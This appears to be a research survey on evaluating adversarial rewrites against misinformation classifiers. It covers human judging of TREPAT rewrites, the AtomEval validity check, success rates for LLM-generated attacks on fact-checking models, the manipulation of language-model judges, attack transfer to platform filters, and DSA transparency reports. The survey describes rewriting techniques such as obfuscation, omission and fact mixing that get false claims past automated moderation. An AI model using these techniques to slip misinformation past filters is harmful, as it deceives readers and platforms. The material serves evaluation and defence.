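In the TREPAT study, Przybyła and colleagues showed two linguists an original text and two rewrites of it, one by TREPAT and one by its strongest rival on the same task and victim classifier. The rewrites appeared in random order, so the linguists didn't know which program had written each one. They could answer "both" or "neither", but the researchers encouraged them to choose one even when the difference was small.

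| Task | Comparisons | TREPAT kept the meaning better | TREPAT sounded more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 63.57% | 52.52% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 65.82% | 40.48% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69.44% | 51.52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75.00% | 59.38% |

The percentages leave out the answers "both" and "neither". Both linguists judged a quarter of the comparisons. Where both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Random guessing between two options would give about 50% agreement, so the preferences on naturalness are weak evidence.

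The comparisons support the claim that TREPAT usually preserves meaning better than rival attacks. In one propaganda text, for example, BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", while TREPAT kept the name and changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data".

However, a judge can prefer a rewrite that isn't valid. If one rewrite of a claim changes the year and the place, and another changes only the year, a judge should prefer the second, but both change the claim's meaning. The answer "neither" would have identified some of these cases, but the study doesn't report how often the linguists gave it. TREPAT's 65.82% on fact checking is therefore compatible with nearly all of its rewrites being valid, or with very few.

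The comparisons also cover only texts on which both programs succeeded within 50 queries. These texts are probably easier to attack and need fewer changes.

### Designing a better check

In a new check, evaluators should sample successful rewrites at random from every task, and from each attacker and victim they want to compare. They should include older programs such as BERT-ATTACK, since the contest's judges saw only the teams' entries. If they care about false posts getting through, they should draw a separate sample from the non-credible texts that the victim had flagged.

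Human judging takes a lot of work. The contest had six teams, five tasks and three victim classifiers, so 100 rewrites from each combination would come to 9,000. Having two judges spend 36 seconds each on every rewrite would take 180 hours in total, and more for news articles. Using only one victim would reduce this to 60 hours. Smaller samples would save more time, but 25 rewrites give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points when half of them pass, so they can only separate very good attacks from very bad ones.

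The judges should answer separate questions about meaning, label and naturalness, because a rewrite can pass one and fail another.

When judges were unsure whether two versions of a scientific claim meant the same thing, Wu and colleagues had them imagine evidence that would support one version but not the other. If such evidence could exist, the meaning had changed. Changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" fails this test because a result of 19% might support only the new version. Calling the method "fantastic" passes because no evidence could bear on that word. The test suits factual claims, but for propaganda it would miss the loaded wording that the label depends on.

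Judges who check whether a rewritten claim has kept its true or false label shouldn't see the original claim, because they might assume that the old label still applies. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims using 23 persuasion techniques. A trained annotator, who didn't see the originals, compared 690 of the rewritten claims with the evidence and marked each as true, false or impossible to decide. The researchers dropped eight techniques that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Appeals to fear did worst, with only two of 30 keeping their label and the other 28 becoming too vague to check. Among the 15 remaining techniques, 90.2% of the rewrites kept their label, 1.6% reversed it and 8.2% became impossible to decide.

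Asking judges whether the label still applies can't replace asking whether the meaning survived, because a rewrite that swaps one false claim for another, like the one that moved David Bowie's sales to Iceland, would pass the first test.

Other tasks need their own version of the label question. For propaganda, trained annotators could look for the 14 techniques in the rewritten sentence. Hyperpartisan news is harder because the label is assigned to the outlet, so judges could instead say whether the political slant is still there.

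To rate naturalness, judges should see the rewrite alone and without highlighting, as a reader would. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) treat how suspicious a text looks as a quality of its own in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. Evaluators could mix rewrites with unaltered texts and ask judges which ones were altered. This would test whether readers overlook lookalike characters, which the contest didn't test.

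The sample should also include some pairs of identical texts, to show how judges use the scale. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers gave identical film reviews an average similarity score of 4.13 out of 5 and identical news texts 4.96, though both should have received 5. An altered film review that scores 4 is therefore close to the practical maximum. Pairs that differ only in one date or name would show whether judges are reading closely enough to notice.

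Evaluators should publish the raw agreement along with kappa, which can be low simply because nearly all the answers are the same. Wu and colleagues' judges agreed on 79% of the claims that two of them had read, but kappa was only 0.25. They had marked 83% of the rewrites as unchanged in meaning, and two people who each gave that answer at random 83% of the time would agree on 72%. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided answers, was 0.71. The judges agreed that few rewrites changed the meaning but often disagreed about which ones did, so evaluators should also publish the individual answers.

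## Checking automatically whether a false claim is still the same claim

Human judges can read only a sample of a benchmark's rewrites. AtomEval, by Cen and colleagues, automates the check of whether a rewrite still makes the same false claim, so evaluators can apply it to every rewrite. It covers only single factual claims that the evidence refutes, such as "*Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010" (the film dates from 2007).

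### How AtomEval checks a rewrite

AtomEval treats a claim as one or more basic statements. Each has a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect whether the statement is true, such as a negation, date, place, quantity, comparison or the word "only". The check has three steps:

1. A language model splits the original claim x into basic statements. Cen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for this on 2,000 claims and rewrites that they had annotated by hand. Its instructions are to extract only what the text asserts and never to correct a false claim.
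2. Another model, DeBERTa-v3, decides whether each of these statements follows from the rewrite x*. Simple rules also check that dates, months, quantities and words like "only" still match.
3. The rewrite is valid if every original statement passes. A single failure makes it invalid.

In symbols, let a₁ to aₖ be the basic statements in x. Pres(a, x*) is 1 if statement a passes step 2 and 0 if it doesn't. The result of the whole check is then

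H(x, x*) = Pres(a₁, x*) × Pres(a₂, x*) × … × Pres(aₖ, x*).

The check requires only that the original claim follow from the rewrite, so the rewrite can add details. One test claim is "Danger UXB is a desk", which is false because *Danger UXB* is a television series. A rewrite that calls it a desk once used in a government office is valid, because it still implies that Danger UXB is a desk. "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" is invalid, because a piece of furniture need not be a desk.

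### Two success rates

Suppose the victim classifier correctly labelled N claims as refuted before the attack. Let Eᵢ be the evidence for claim i, which stays the same throughout, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) and the validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) are:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x*ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ refuted]

VASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x*ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ refuted] × H(xᵢ, x*ᵢ)

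Both rates have the same denominator, so the difference between them is the share of claims where the attack changed the label with an invalid rewrite.

Cen and colleagues illustrate this with two rewrites of the claim about *Reign Over Me*. A natural way to split the claim is into "*Reign Over Me* is an American film" and "*Reign Over Me* was made in 2010". Mistral-7B's rewrite dates the film to 2007 and adds that some insiders put the filming in 2005. It drops the statement about 2010, so H = 0. GPT-4.1's rewrite cites insider reports that the film "was in fact an American production made in 2010", which keeps both statements, so H = 1. Both rewrites changed the victim's label. If the test contained only these two rewrites, the ASR would be 2/2 = 100% and the VASR 1/2 = 50%.

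GPT-4.1's version is less clear than it looks, because a report that something happened can be wrong. The words "in fact" come close to asserting the date, but "some say it was made in 2010" would not. The rule for dates would find 2010 in either version, so the check depends on DeBERTa to detect the hedge.

### What happened to 4,000 rewrites

Cen and colleagues took 400 refuted claims from FEVER and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite each one in five ways, adapted from attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues:

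- **Colloquial:** use everyday language or different words.
- **Complex:** combine several statements, or refer to people and dates indirectly.
- **Fact mixing:** blend in names or facts from other contexts.
- **Omission:** remove or weaken important details.
- **Addition:** add one plausible detail that the evidence doesn't support.

The two generators were given the evidence but had only one try per rewrite, with no feedback from the victim classifier. The victims were BERT and Gemma 7B, both trained on FEVER. BERT had correctly labelled 331 of the original claims as refuted, and Gemma 375. The table shows the ASR followed by the VASR, in percent.

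| Rewrite | Generator | Against Gemma 7B | Against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial | GPT-4.1 | 17.07 → 2.40 | 12.69 → 10.27 |
| Colloquial | Mistral-7B | 40.53 → 4.80 | 25.68 → 9.67 |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.00 → 7.47 | 57.10 → 51.66 |
| Complex | Mistral-7B | 68.27 → 8.80 | 90.03 → 15.11 |
| Fact mixing | GPT-4.1 | 16.53 → 8.27 | 31.12 → 13.29 |
| Fact mixing | Mistral-7B | 37.07 → 4.27 | 58.61 → 14.20 |
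| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.07 → 2.13 | 25.08 → 1.51 |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 78.40 → 0.27 | 49.85 → 0.00 |
| Addition | GPT-4.1 | 2.93 → 2.93 | 11.18 → 11.18 |
| Addition | Mistral-7B | 41.87 → 6.67 | 38.97 → 12.69 |

Over the whole table, the attacks changed 2,644 labels, and AtomEval accepted 642 of those rewrites (24%).

The largest drop is for Mistral-7B's omission rewrites against Gemma, where only one of 294 successes was valid. This is unsurprising because the prompt asked for details to be removed from the claim, which usually produces a different claim. In the earlier research behind this type of rewrite, attackers removed details from the evidence, which left the claim unchanged. Even without the omission rewrites, only 32% of the successes were valid, so much of the problem has other causes.

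The attack success rate (ASR) can rank attackers wrongly. In complex rewrites against BERT, Mistral-7B changed 298 labels and GPT-4.1 changed 189, but only 50 of Mistral-7B's successes were valid, compared with 171 of GPT-4.1's.

In some cases the gap is small or absent. All of GPT-4.1's successful additions were valid, though there were only 48 across the two victims. Nearly all its successful complex rewrites were also valid, as were 34 of its 42 successful colloquial rewrites against BERT. Overall, 49% of GPT-4.1's successes were valid, compared with 14% of Mistral's. A generator that follows instructions well may therefore need little correction on some types of rewrite. But evaluators can't assume this in advance, because the success rate of GPT-4.1's colloquial rewrites against Gemma fell from 17.07% to 2.40% when only valid rewrites were counted.

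The comparison between victims also changes. Gemma and BERT look about equally vulnerable by ASR, which averages 35% and 40% over the ten rows, but the average VASR is 5% against Gemma and 14% against BERT. A validity check might also reverse BODEGA's finding that BERT-ATTACK does better against Gemma 7B than against BERT on fact checking, though BERT-ATTACK swaps words, which is a different kind of rewrite.

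AtomEval also sorts the invalid rewrites by what went wrong. Of the 2,002 invalid successes, 93% had lost or weakened an important detail, and 60% had replaced part of the false claim with something the evidence supports (some did both). For example, GPT-4.1 turned the desk claim into "Danger UXB is a television series", so the victim model was correct to no longer label it refuted.

Some of the other invalid rewrites had no correct label, because the victim classifiers could probably choose only "supported" or "refuted". For example, Mistral-7B rewrote the desk claim as a statement that a device for dealing with explosives "is often a TV series setting", which the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

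### Why similarity and fluency filters miss the problem

Many attack studies screen rewrites for similarity or fluency, so Cen and colleagues tested whether such filters would remove the same rewrites as AtomEval. Their similarity filter kept successful rewrites that scored at least 0.65 for similarity to the original using Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences. Their fluency filter kept successful rewrites with a perplexity of at most 100, meaning the wording was fairly predictable to the language model GPT-2.

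| Attack | ASR | After similarity filter | After fluency filter | VASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, omission, against Gemma 7B | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
| Mistral-7B, complex, against BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |

The similarity filter removed only three of GPT-4.1's 154 successful omission rewrites, while AtomEval rejected 146. Changing the year in a sentence about a film leaves it very similar to the original, and a false claim can still be fluent without its decisive detail.

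A stricter similarity threshold might make the check less accurate, because it would tend to remove valid rewrites first. GPT-4.1's successful omission rewrites against BERT had an average similarity of 0.840, but only 6% were valid. Its successful complex rewrites had a lower average similarity, 0.803, and 90% were valid.

The fluency filter also rejects valid rewrites. AtomEval accepted all 37 of GPT-4.1's successful additions against BERT, but the fluency filter kept only 33. Leite and colleagues decided against a similarity filter for a similar reason. One of their rewrites turned a false claim into the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The slogan was still false, but its BERTScore was only 0.45.

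Researchers knew these filters were weak before language models were commonly used for attacks. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that four widely used word-replacement methods often produced invalid substitutes, and that the usual checks on meaning and grammar were "highly insufficient" for detecting the resulting bad examples.

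### Repairing the invalid rewrites

If an attack works only because it changed the claim, restoring the original meaning should make the attack fail. Cen and colleagues tested this on 40 invalid successes, 20 against each victim. They gave GPT-4.1 the original claim, the rewrite and AtomEval's diagnosis, and asked it to restore the lost meaning with as few changes as possible.

All 40 repaired rewrites passed AtomEval's check, but only nine still fooled the victim (seven of the 20 for BERT and two of the 20 for Gemma). This suggests that most of the original successes depended on the changed meaning. The sample is small, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. Each rewrite also had just one repair, and an attacker who kept trying different repairs would probably recover more of the successes.

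The perfect pass rate says less about the quality of the repairs, because the checker that approved them had also supplied the diagnosis.

### How accurate the checker is

Two experts judged 400 pairs of claims and rewrites, 40 for each combination of generator and type of rewrite. Their agreement before they settled their differences was high (kappa 0.84). Measured against their final judgements, AtomEval had a precision of 80.95%, which is the share of the rewrites it accepted that people also judged valid. Its recall was 94.44%, which is the share of the valid rewrites that it accepted. It accepted 52.5% of the sample, so the counts must have been:

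| | People: valid | People: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomEval: valid | 170 | 40 | 210 |
| AtomEval: invalid | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

AtomEval accepted 18% of the invalid rewrites and rejected 6% of the valid ones. It is too lenient overall, classifying 210 rewrites as valid when people counted 180.

The effect on the VASR is harder to estimate because the experts' sample included rewrites that hadn't changed any label. Valid rewrites are rarer among the successes, so wrongly accepted ones could make up a larger share of those counted as valid. If AtomEval had wrongly accepted 18% of the invalid successes and missed 6% of the valid ones, only about 210 of the 2,644 successes would really be valid, instead of 642.

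But the error rate can't be the same for every type of rewrite. At an 18% error rate, AtomEval would have accepted about 50 of Mistral's 294 successful omission rewrites against Gemma, but it accepted only one. Its errors must be more common for other types of rewrite, and Cen and colleagues don't break them down by type. The VASR figures are probably too high, but the audit doesn't show by how much. A separate audit of successful rewrites would give a better estimate.

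Splitting the claim into parts helps. When Cen and colleagues split the claim and compared the parts using an explicit rule, their checker wrongly accepted 40 rewrites, compared with 110 when it judged validity directly from the full texts. When they kept the split but dropped the rule, it wrongly accepted 52 and rejected 44 valid rewrites instead of 10.

AtomEval can also accept a rewrite that the evidence no longer refutes, a problem that better models wouldn't fix. For the desk claim, one of GPT-4.1's complex rewrites describes Danger UXB as a type of desk that shares its name with a well-known television series. AtomEval accepts the rewrite because it still says that Danger UXB is a desk. But the evidence describes the series, so it doesn't refute a claim about a desk with the same name. Cen and colleagues' definition requires the evidence to refute a valid rewrite for the same reason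 as the original, but their check compares only the two claims. The highest VASR in the study, 51.66%, is for complex rewrites by GPT-4.1, and some of those successes may have the same problem. Evaluators could catch such cases by also checking whether the evidence still refutes the rewrite.

### Stricter and looser rules

Other recent attacks on fact-checking systems define a valid rewrite differently. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the original and the rewrite to follow from each other during the search for a rewrite. For the final score, it requires only that the two don't contradict each other, and people check the cases that fail the stricter test. Leite and colleagues require only that the claim keep its true or false label. The next table applies these rules to three of GPT-4.1's rewrites of "Danger UXB is a desk", plus a plain rewording.

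| Rewrite | Each follows from the other | Original follows from rewrite (AtomEval) | No contradiction | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A desk is what Danger UXB is" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A desk once used in a government office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A piece of furniture | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A television series | No | No | No | No |

The rules differ most on rewrites that make a claim vaguer. The most effective technique in Leite and colleagues' study was obfuscation, such as replacing "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season". Their annotator judged that 28 of 30 such rewrites kept their label. On FEVER, obfuscation made a RoBERTa classifier accept 38% of the false claims it had caught before, even when it had the correct evidence. AtomEval would probably reject many of these rewrites, because nobody could recover "Thanksgiving" from "holiday season".

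Neither rule is right for every purpose. An attacker who wants to spread a particular false date fails if the date is removed, but a vaguer claim may be enough for one who only wants readers to believe that the event happened.

### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o both write the attacks and judge whether each one kept the original's core assertion. They acknowledge that a model may favour text from its own family, so they added two similarity thresholds based on other models. They set these thresholds using 200 pairs that three people judged with an agreement of 0.61, but none of the pairs came from the attack.

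The successful rewrites used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. These words weaken a claim, and similarity scores won't reliably show the difference, but Bethany and colleagues regard the change as one of style. *CAMOUFLAGE*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, told human annotators to accept a rewrite that kept the fundamental idea, regardless of its level of detail. Under that instruction, a rewrite that left out a false date could be acceptable.

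Some language-model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether meaning was equivalent in 150 examples. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. AtomEval's counts above give a kappa of 0.75 with its experts, but the texts and questions were different, so this doesn't show that AtomEval is the better judge.

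Outside fact checking, entailment models, which decide whether one text follows from another, also seem to do better than similarity scores. *D-Judge* (2026) compared both with human judgements of 100 rewritten chatbot answers, and the entailment check agreed with people more often. Its precision was 90%, higher than AtomEval's, partly because people had judged about 75 of the 100 rewrites acceptable. The reported figures imply that it accepted six of the 25 unacceptable rewrites, or 24%, compared with 18% for AtomEval. Precision alone is therefore a poor way to compare checkers tested on different samples.

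A judge can also look accurate if most rewrites hardly differ from the original. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for rewording text, guards against this by reporting edit distance next to the judge's verdicts. Its judge was also a stronger model than the one that wrote the rewrites.

A greater risk comes from attackers that adapt to the checker. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests 15 ways of manipulating language-model judges and notes that small changes to a text can alter their verdicts. AtomEval's rewrites came from generators that never saw its verdicts. If an attacker kept rewriting a claim until the classifier changed its label and AtomEval accepted the result, the search would also favor rewrites that AtomEval wrongly accepts. A similar problem arose in the InCrediblAE contest, where TextTrojaners chose rewrites by their BLEURT score. Evaluators who let an attack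 use the checker should therefore have people judge a sample of the final rewrites, or score them with a different checker that the attack didn't use.

### Articles, propaganda and threads

AtomEval's rule that every statement must survive suits short claims, most of which contain only one or two statements, but it is too strict for a news article. Suppose AtomEval checked 30 claims in an article separately, with a 94.44% chance of accepting each faithfully preserved claim. If its errors were independent, it would accept a faithful rewrite of the whole article only 18% of the time (0.9444³⁰).

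Splitting longer texts into claims introduces further errors. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, manually reviewed 120 text segments that a program had split into claims and found problems in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. These problems barely affected its average scores, but under an all-or-nothing rule one of them could make an entire article fail. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting can strip away context, so it rechecks pieces of evidence against the full claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) argues that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable label.

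An article checker would first have to identify the allegations that decide the label, then check those strictly while allowing small errors elsewhere. Current studies of rewritten articles mostly assume that the label stays the same. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (October 2026) had a language model rewrite articles to express different emotions and gave each version the original's label. The researchers read only a subset of the rewrites, in which the main factual claims had generally survived. A forced change of tone can introduce errors that are easy to miss in such a check, as Tahmasebi and colleagues found with altered quotations.

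AtomEval's rule could wrongly accept or reject rewrites of propaganda. It would accept a neutral rewrite that kept every fact but removed the loaded language, even though that language was the reason for the label. It would reject a rewrite that changed an unimportant date but left the propaganda intact. Some propaganda takes the form of questions, which may contain no statement to extract. A suitable checker would have to detect whether the original propaganda technique was still present, and evaluators would need to validate it against trained annotators.

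For rumour threads, the checker could test the first post, since the label depends only on that post. It would also have to detect changes in how the post presents its source. Adding "police confirm" to a rumour preserves the story, so AtomEval would accept the edit, but the post now cites the police as a source.

The COVID-19 task might need the least adaptation, because each tweet is already paired with a false claim that it either supports or doesn't. An evaluator could check whether a rewritten tweet still supports that claim and ignore the tweet's other statements. But tweets often express support through sarcasm or a shared link, so a model trained on plain sentences would need testing on tweets first.

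## What a benchmark score says about a system in use

Suppose a platform is considering a BERT classifier for checking factual claims. In the BODEGA benchmark, this classifier had an F-score of 0.94 on unaltered texts, but BERT-ATTACK changed the label of 62% of the refuted claims that the classifier had correctly identified. This shows that an accurate classifier can still be easy to fool. The platform can also use the result to compare BERT with other classifiers tested with the same attack on the same texts.

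It doesn't show that 62% of such claims would get past the platform's checks. Among the false claims that the classifier would normally catch,

share that gets through = a × v × m,

where a is the share whose label the attacker changes, v is the share of those rewrites that are valid, and m is the share of the valid ones that the platform's other checks miss. A benchmark measures a, and human judges can estimate v. Only the platform can measure m.

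Published values of v for fact checking vary widely. In BODEGA's sample of 20 high-scoring rewrites, 15 passed. The judges in the InCrediblAE contest accepted 11% of OpenFact's rewrites. With v at 75% and no other checks, 46.5% of the claims would get through (0.62 × 0.75 × 1). With v at 11% and other checks that catch half of the valid rewrites, 3.4% would. The platform's conditions would also change a.

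### How a benchmark differs from a platform

In the table below, "too severe" means BODEGA makes a classifier look easier to evade than it would be in use. "Too lenient" means the opposite.

| Condition | In BODEGA | On a platform | BODEGA is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The attacker sees the classifier's score | Users see a decision, sometimes with a reason | Too severe |
| Tries | No limit | The platform may block repeated attempts | Too severe |
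| Signals | One model reads one text | The platform may also use account history and user reports | Usually too severe |
| Human review | None | Moderators see some posts | Too severe if they also see posts that the classifier passed |
| Readers | Nobody has to believe the text | Readers may ignore or report odd wording | Too severe |
| Attacker | Eight existing programs edit a given text | People can write a new text and change tactics | Too lenient |
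| Topics | Texts from older collections | New stories appear every day | Probably too lenient |

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences and argue that the simulation is still close enough to real conditions to be informative. Most of the differences make the benchmark too severe, but its scores aren't a safe upper limit, because OpenFact scored much higher on rumours.

A real search can be much slower and less informative, as TikTok's ad review shows. According to TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, the company reviews every ad before it appears, usually within 24 hours. It tells rejected advertisers the reason and whether the decision was automated, but the report doesn't mention a score. If each answer took a day, the 26 tries behind the "Despite" example would take almost four weeks.

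Human review helps only if the reviewers see the altered text. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to prioritise moderators' work rather than to make final decisions, since people can easily notice many of the edits. But if the classifier decides which posts reach fact-checkers, as in Facebook's 2018 system, a rewrite that fools it avoids the fact-checkers too. TikTok has a better safeguard for ads. It may review them again after a user report, after a certain number of views, or as part of a random sample, and none of these triggers depends on the classifier's output.

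Human review may be rare for ordinary posts. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. These figures don't show how many posts moderators checked and left online.

Odd wording can also make a successful rewrite useless. Przybyła and colleagues read 67 propaganda sentences that XARELLO had altered to get past BERT. Readers might overlook "hypoclipically" in place of "hypocritically", but probably not "my us" in place of "from the american people". When XARELLO replaced an emotive noun with a pronoun or a vaguer noun, about half of the results were ungrammatical. In the TREPAT study, also by Przybyła and colleagues, language models often replaced crude or toxic language with euphemisms that didn't suit the rest of the text.

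### Signals other than the text

A platform can judge the account as well as the post. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested how much this helps when bots rewrite their posts. The data came from 2,432 Twitter accounts in 2017 and 2018. Reviewers had labelled 1,045 of the accounts as bots and 1,387 as humans. One classifier used 12 features of the text, such as the number of links and hashtags in the user's biography and in one post. Another used 24 features of the account, including its age, its follower count and the form of its username.

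Katyal trained the classifiers on 70% of the accounts and kept 730 for testing. A script then edited the posts of the bots in the test set. It reduced links, hashtags and mentions to numbers typical of human users, and toned down capital letters and repeated exclamation marks.

The study uses the same AUC measure as RADAR, here the probability that a random bot gets a higher "bot" score than a random human. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, meaning it ranked about 79 of every 100 bot-human pairs correctly, down from about 84. The account classifier stayed at 0.981, and a third classifier that used both kinds of feature stayed at 0.984.

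The account classifier's result couldn't have changed, because none of its features depends on the wording of a post. The 0.981 shows that account history identified these bots well, but the test included no attack on account history. Bot operators could buy old accounts, for example, and Katyal notes that a grey market for them exists. The verified badge has also become less informative. In this dataset 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots had one, but X has since started selling verification.

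The drop for the text classifier is hard to generalise too. The script did not change vocabulary or phrasing, so a language model could probably lower the classifier's performance further. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the text classifier only counted things like words, links and capitals. A BERT classifier, which processes the words themselves, might be affected quite differently.

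For news and claims, the main obstacle is that the label concerns credibility, not whether an account is automated. An account's age and followers are useful evidence of automation but much weaker evidence of whether a particular statement is true. A real person with a ten-year-old account can share a false story. Account history might still help a platform find networks of new accounts that spread the same rumour, but evaluators would have to test this on posts with credibility labels.

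Some signals outside the text are also easy to manipulate. In the *CogniDir* experiments on detectors that use readers' comments, attacks with more malicious comments succeeded more often. Training the *CogniDir* detector on such comments reduced the average success rate by 45%, to 11.6%.

### Whether attacks carry over to another classifier

An outsider who can't query a platform's classifier freely could search for rewrites that fool a BERT model on their own computer, then post those rewrites on the platform. This plan depends on *transfer of examples*, meaning that the same altered text also fools a second classifier. *Transfer of methods* means that the same program succeeds against the second classifier after searching again with new queries.

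The distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict between the BODEGA and XARELLO papers. The prediction that classifiers built on BERT share weaknesses is mainly about how vulnerable those classifiers are, while the statement that adversarial examples don't transfer is about individual texts. Przybyła and colleagues support both claims with arguments rather than experiments.

Tests on misinformation classifiers show that an attack method can work against different models. XARELLO, trained separately against each model, changed nearly every fact-checking label from BERT, BiLSTM and Gemma 2B. Other methods transfer poorly. DeepWordBug's misspellings, for example, often fooled BERT on this task but rarely fooled Gemma. A platform that switches models may therefore stop one attack but remain open to another.

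The evidence on individual examples is less direct:

- The articles that Wu, Guo and Hooi had restyled lowered detectors' scores, although GPT-3.5 wrote them without querying any detector. They exploit a common reliance on style, whereas a search against one classifier may find a word that matters only to that classifier.
- The rules that Thorne and colleagues learned from one model's mistakes also caused errors in other fact-checking systems, but partly because many of the new claims were broken.
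- Le and colleagues (2020), whose work the BODEGA paper describes, prepared misleading comments using a substitute classifier trained on the victim's own training data. An outsider wouldn't normally have a platform's data.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a paper on image models, cites a finding that nobody can reliably predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model. An attacker might know that 20 of 100 examples will probably work but not which 20, and each failure risks drawing the platform's attention.

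BODEGA's software saves every successful rewrite, so evaluators could measure transfer between text classifiers cheaply. For classifiers A and B, they could take the texts that both had labelled correctly and calculate

transfer rate from A to B = rewrites that fool both A and B / rewrites that fool A.

BERT-ATTACK produced 386 successful rewrites of hyperpartisan news against BERT, so testing them on another classifier would take at most 386 queries. Evaluators should also test random edits of the same size, in case the second classifier changes its label after almost any edit. People would need to check that the rewrites were valid, since two good classifiers should both change their labels if a rewrite makes a false claim true.

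Evaluators could find out why adversarial rewrites transfer between classifiers by varying the model and the training data separately. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses this approach for detectors of AI-generated images. If rewrites transferred between two BERT classifiers trained on different data, but not from a BERT classifier to a Gemma classifier trained on the same data, the shared model would be the likely reason for the transfer.

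### What platforms disclose

Przybyła and colleagues suggested in the BODEGA paper that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) might make platforms reveal more about their automated moderation. The European Commission explains that the act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large platforms.

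The next table gives five platforms' own figures. Recall here is the share of rule-breaking content that the system found.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed 48% of violations, which is possible if violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 broke the rules, missed violations and false alarms together would make up only about 0.05% of all posts. YouTube's recall would mean its systems found about one violation in 670, so YouTube may have measured something different from the other platforms.

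These figures cover all kinds of rule-breaking content, and platforms break them down by language or country, if at all, so they don't show how well a system handles false claims, let alone reworded ones. Also, a reworded post that gets past the system lowers measured recall only if someone later discovers it.

Precision is even less informative about evasion. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", which matches the precision in the table. A filter could keep that precision while missing every reworded post. Misinformation was also not among TikTok's most common reasons for removal, which were regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes.

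Removal counts are similarly limited because they don't reveal how much went undetected, as medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) points out. It reports that Meta removed 5,455,002 ads in the first half of 2026, including 67,225 for misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. TikTok removed 2,044 ads in the EU under its misinformation rules in the second half of 2025. Users had already seen those ads about 1.13 million times, so at least some had passed the first review. The report doesn't show whether rewording helped them pass.

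The disclosures don't show how often a person was involved. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) brought platforms and regulators together on 2 December to discuss the database and the reports.

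Outside reviews add some evidence, but on other questions. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved. People choose which decisions to dispute, so the figure doesn't contradict a high overall precision. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the annual risk assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

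### Why researchers simulate attacks

Researchers could learn more about a platform's filter by posting altered false stories and seeing which ones stayed online. In the TREPAT paper, Przybyła and colleagues reject this approach because every success could spread more misinformation. They add that it would break the platforms' terms of service and be illegal in most countries. They conclude that simulation under largely realistic conditions is the best option.

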